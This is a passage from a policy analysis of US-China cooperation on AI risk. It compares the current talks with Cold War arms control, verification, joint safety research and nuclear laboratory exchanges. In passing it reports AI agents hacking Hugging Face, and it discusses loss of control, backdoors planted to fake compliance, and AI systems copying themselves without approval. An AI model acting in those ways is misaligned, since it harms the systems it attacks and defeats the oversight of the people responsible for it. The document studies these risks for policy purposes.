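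| Incident channel | Both governments | Agreed, but not known to be working |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication | Both governments | Promised |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | United States only | Expected |
| Humans involved in military decisions | United States only | Reported, with no published text |

The dialogue's next exchange was due in November, but by 17 November neither government had given a date for it. It is unclear whether the exchange took place, unless the governments count the Shenzhen summit as that exchange.

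Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that the United States was trimming the summit's agenda and presenting the summit as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Most of the two countries' known unfinished business is economic. They have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

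## Which of these conditions hold for catastrophic AI risk

Which conditions hold depends on the type of catastrophe. Criminals, terrorists or other third parties could use a model to attack banks or make a biological weapon. A developer could lose control of a system, so that it acts in ways nobody intended and nobody can stop it. Or military AI could malfunction in a crisis and make one side think the other had attacked. The table applies the main conditions from the Cold War cases to each danger.

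| Condition | Misuse by third parties | Loss of control | Military accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides are in danger | Holds | Disputed | Holds |
| Neither gains much on the other | Holds for warnings, disputed for limits on releasing models | Fails for a pause or a cap | Holds for warnings |
| Little to disclose | Holds for general testing methods | Disputed | Holds for warnings |
| Each can check the other | Holds for openly released models | Fails at present | Fails |
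| Stopping would quickly hurt the side that stopped | Fails so far | Fails so far | Holds in a crisis |

### Who is in danger

Misuse is the clearest shared danger. Models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 have found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that a criminal could use such a model anywhere, whichever country built it. Some Chinese experts agree. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University worries about AI giving non-state groups new means of attack, according to a May 2026 newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The closest Cold War parallel is non-proliferation, because the American and Chinese governments both want to have these abilities themselves and keep them from others. Other countries may resent that, as India resented non-proliferation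 in the 1960s. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says in the same newsletter that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers.

Xiao also worries about military accidents. Both sides have an interest in avoiding a war that neither intends, as the American and Soviet navies did.

People disagree much more about loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi sounds more cautious. Chinese experts have become more concerned. One of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks warned in May that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. According to Singer, Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said its results resembled Anthropic's. But there has been no AI disaster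 as convincing as Hiroshima. OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July, which gave both governments a real case to study but was not a catastrophe.

Even complete agreement about the danger would not be enough to produce cooperation. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both knew what an atomic bomb could do, but the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy still failed.

### One model with many uses

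The polio strains that Sabin sent to Leningrad were of little use to an army, whereas a frontier model can write commercial software, find weaknesses in a power grid and help plan a military operation. A limit on such models would therefore cost both countries money and weaken their militaries, and each would watch closely to see which lost more.

Either the United States or China would almost certainly lose more than the other by agreeing to limit AI development. If both stopped developing stronger models while the United States was ahead, China might use the time to catch up by other means. If they agreed on a permanent cap that only American companies had reached, China would have to stay behind. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, draw the same lesson for AI from the Baruch Plan.

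A warning about an accident has no such effect on the balance, and neither do some rules on military use. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, but he wants the two countries to agree on red lines for its use. Such rules could leave both arsenals as strong as before.

### Companies, speed and copies

In most of the Cold War cases, governments owned the dangerous technology, such as the warheads, the warships and the Soviet reactors, whereas private companies build the leading AI models. This makes it harder for a government to keep its promises, since it may not know what its companies are doing. But companies can cooperate when governments won't. Nuclear plant operators set up their own system of inspections after Chernobyl, while governments were still refusing binding ones. At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu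 AI signed safety commitments for companies, even though China did not join the governments' statement.

Rapid change in AI makes limits harder to agree on and enforce. The Biological Weapons Convention took almost six years to go from a British draft to entry into force, and an agreement that named particular AI models would be out of date much sooner. Developers also update models after release, and users discover new abilities in them.

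Speed also makes cheating more tempting. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, a successful secret build-up was worth 50, the reward for honesty was 10 and an attempt cost 1. With those numbers, inspections can deter cheating only if an attempt has at most a 22% chance of succeeding in each period. Above 22%, even certain detection would not deter cheating, because too many attempts would succeed before anyone could catch them. If a company could make a decisive advance in a few months, an agreement would need very frequent checks or a much larger reward for honesty.

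A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can copy them quickly. Once a company publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, so an agreement between two governments would not bind the people who have already downloaded the model. A rule against publishing would also restrict Chinese companies more than American ones, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs secret.

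Open release does help cooperation in one way, because it lets American officials download a Chinese model and test its safeguards without asking permission, much as Swedish stations could measure Soviet fallout. They cannot do this with models that a company or an army keeps private.

### Can either side check?

Vaynman and Volpe think arms control is hardest when a technology is widely used and its peaceful and military forms are difficult to tell apart. AI has both features. A data centre that trains a model for office work looks much like one that trains a model for hacking, and an inspector inside either could learn a great deal about the country's industry and defences.

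Some researchers are more hopeful about checking hardware. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker, who argues that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification was if governments focused on advanced chips and developed the methods early enough. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make. But they give off no radiation, so they are harder to find than uranium, and controlling chips does little about a model whose weights are already public.

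These difficulties matter less for warnings. A government that receives a false alarm or no alarm is in a bad position, but it has not given up any of its own defences in return.

### Closer economic ties

The United States and the Soviet Union traded little, but the United States and China trade heavily and share a good deal of science. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety.

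These ties give each country more to lose if an AI disaster damages the other's economy. They also give each government more ways to punish the other, which makes linkage tempting. So far, American officials have tried to prevent one kind of linkage. They kept chip export controls out of their September proposal for an incident alert system, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Singer likewise rejects any deal that would trade easier access to chips for Chinese promises on safety, but China wants the chips and has little reason to share that view.

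The talks are otherwise poorly placed to survive a serious quarrel. They are prominent, senior officials run them, and either president could end them in a day without immediate harm to his own country. In these respects they resemble the 1972 science committees more than the annual naval reviews. They also have no obvious neutral host, because the United States has left the WHO and rejects a central role for the United Nations on AI. The navies managed without a host, but they had a practical problem that recurred every year.

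### Which safety research rivals could share

The study by Bucknall and colleagues asks which kinds of technical safety research the two countries could do together without harming their own security. It identifies four risks. Joint research could advance dangerous AI abilities in general, or it could help the rival more than oneself. It could expose secrets about other technology, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. And a partner could do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a backdoor, a secret way in, in shared software. The researchers then judged how serious each risk was in four areas of work:

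| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

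Verification methods are ways of proving a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. They suit cooperation between rivals because they mostly confirm what a developer has already said, and the parties can decide beforehand which claims to check. The main risks are that a country might have to reveal details of its chips, or that one side might build in a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

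Shared protocols set out good practice, such as how to define an AI incident and which incidents a company should report. They do best because they can draw on what both sides already know. Even so, a country may try to write standards that favour its own companies.

Infrastructure includes shared computers and software, which a partner could use for almost any purpose. Evaluations, which test what a model can do, are also risky to share, because the techniques testers need to find a model's full ability can also make the model more useful. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. Tests for biological or cyber weapons also require knowledge that governments keep secret.

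The ratings are informed judgments that, by design, cover only the risks of working together and not the benefits of each area. Protocols may score well partly because they involve so little new knowledge, and if so, they may also prevent few disasters. Inventing a verification method together is also much easier than letting a rival use it in one's own data centres.

The two rankings of risk and usefulness may differ most on testing. Singer would start with testing because tests for extreme risks are still crude in both countries. Bessent has put it on the agenda for the official talks. Singer would have the two sides compare how they organise teams that try to make a model misbehave, but not their methods for getting it to disclose sensitive data or their specialist knowledge in fields like biology. He also wants American developers to help decide what is safe to discuss, since they know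 their models best, though they have interests of their own.

### Topics both countries already write about

Another way to choose subjects is to look for what both countries already care about. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 44 documents from governments, companies and legal scholars in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They read the documents in the original languages, sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed, and graded the agreement between the two countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

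Agreement was strong on telling users how a system works, making systems reliable, using AI to improve safety, and bringing companies, experts and officials together. It was moderate on dangerous abilities, cybersecurity and most kinds of testing. It was weak on privacy, risk assessments, disclosure of information, legal liability, and controls on data and computing power.

The researchers recommended different subjects for different groups:

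- governments should discuss tests for abilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced models from non-state groups
- standards bodies should work on the reliability of commercial products
- companies should work on labelling AI-generated content
- unofficial talks should take up newer ideas, such as registering powerful models

There is therefore less agreement on the topics recommended to governments than on some others. For example, China and the United States both worried about AI and chemical weapons, but a Chinese state think tank's tests treated hazardous chemicals mainly as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography, while American officials asked whether a model would make a weapon easier to build. A Chinese draft standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft left them out.

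This method is better at showing where a conversation could begin than where it would do the most good, as the researchers acknowledge. The American side of the comparison also relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The findings are probably most useful as a record of how each government framed the problem before the talks resumed.

### The case against cooperating

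Opponents of cooperation can point out that safety work often makes AI more capable. RAND gives several examples. Training a model on human ratings can make it follow American values or those of the Chinese Communist Party. A test of how well a model helps with hacking can also help developers train a model that is better at it. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese developers with limited access to chips. Making AI safer may also encourage armies to use it in more places before it is dependable.

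Experts can leak technology unintentionally during talks because they have to explain why a method works. Some Americans also think that a lead over China is better protection than any agreement. A company that is well ahead can delay a release to test it without being overtaken. RAND argues that even a few months could matter if progress speeds up.

The argument about the lead is strongest for a direct contest between the two governments and weaker for the three dangers considered here. A lead does not stop a criminal from using a model that is already public or prevent a false alarm between two armies. If a developer loses control of a system, it may well be the leading developer. A lead may also be hard to keep. Hatz cites Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, where Soviet spies obtained key ideas despite extreme security. Ord expects rival AI teams to stay close behind for the same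 reason, leaving the leader little time for safety work.

Talks also reveal information to both sides. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, cites Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who says that talks let the United States see where Chinese AI is going. She adds that this could help Americans understand China's weaknesses and even exploit them. That may persuade sceptics in Washington to support talks, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say very little.

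RAND recommends avoiding most technical matters and discussing incident reporting, risk management, red lines and how to run a safety institute. Americans might learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's main AI regulations at the time required in some form. RAND's advice fits the Cold War record fairly well, since the 1971 accident agreement also relied on warnings and left each side to design its own safeguards. But risk assessment and disclosure were among the subjects on which Siddiqui and colleagues found the least agreement. China may also object to the terms. Cai Cuihong says it would not accept being brought into frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

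RAND cites as precedent the nuclear weapon lock that American officials told Moscow about in 1962. The comparison works for safety measures that one side can explain in a sentence and the other can carry out by itself, such as testing a model for weapons knowledge before releasing it. It works less well for methods that are part of how a model is trained, which resemble the later locks that were too closely tied to warhead design to share. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a reliable way to stop AI systems from copying or improving themselves without approval would be worth sharing, provided that sharing it revealed no secrets. Nobody has such a method yet, so it is unclear whether it would be simple enough to share.

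### The American and Chinese nuclear laboratories

China also once asked the United States for help with permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts that the request came in the early 1980s, when Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take rock samples home. The US Department of Energy refused the request, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. This was a weak reason, because China already counted as one of the five recognised nuclear powers.

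Hecker led a delegation to China's main weapons laboratory in October 1994. The Americans had concluded that Chinese warheads were less safe than their own and might produce a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive inside them went off by accident. The Chinese scientists were interested in working on the problem. They set off a nuclear test at Lop Nur that week without telling the delegation.

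US officials feared espionage and limited the cooperation to less sensitive subjects, such as protecting nuclear material and checking treaty compliance. Joint projects began in 1997, and in June 1998 the two sides demonstrated a complete system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material at an institute in Beijing.

In 1999, a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing warhead designs, and the accusation ended the exchange. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information by spying, and that this had probably sped up some of its work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American ones, and it warned against abandoning scientific contacts. Hecker says nobody has ever proved the accusations of spying at Los Alamos. American agencies discouraged further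 contact anyway, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the laboratories.

From 2003, both sides tried to restart the cooperation. Qian Shaojun, the general in charge of Chinese weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier work had been legal and had benefited both countries. Officials in George W. Bush's administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Qian insisted on both, partly because the Cox report had humiliated Chinese scientists, whose own families believed they had copied their weapons. The two governments could not agree on what the cooperation had achieved, so it did not resume. If they had signed a joint account of its benefits in 1998, Qian might already have had the statement he wanted.

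Civilian cooperation recovered better. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. But the United States lost most of its insight into the Chinese weapons programme, while Russian weapons laboratories kept working with the Chinese.

Hecker, who helped create the exchange, thinks ending it was a mistake, but some of his evidence supports ending it. He believes Chinese scientists came mainly to learn how American laboratories were organised and how their researchers worked, and that China later rebuilt its weapons complex along American lines. Visits can therefore help a rival even if nobody discloses a secret. Hecker replies that China was capable of building a modern programme by itself, so the United States lost information by cutting contact without holding China back for long.

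The same could happen to AI researchers. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Department of Energy of letting China exploit American research, and Hecker thinks it sounds alarmingly like the Cox report. In a poll commissioned by NTI, 85% of registered American voters supported working with China to reduce AI risks. That is encouraging, but support might fall during a spy scandal.

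### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. Critics of such comparisons point to much the same differences as those described above, often when objecting to proposals for an AI version of the IAEA. The IAEA's inspectors can measure uranium but would have much more trouble measuring software.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two subjects differ. It can supply ideas such as deterrence, show which policies are unlikely to work for AI, and make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing, though such proposals can also waste years. Her general point is fair, and the critics' objections apply to some nuclear precedents much more than to others. They apply more to inspections, because inspectors need something to count, than to telephone calls about accidents, which can be made whether a warhead or a computer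 program caused the accident. The comparison is least helpful for the misuse of openly released models, because anyone can download them, and nobody could get a warhead that way during the Cold War.
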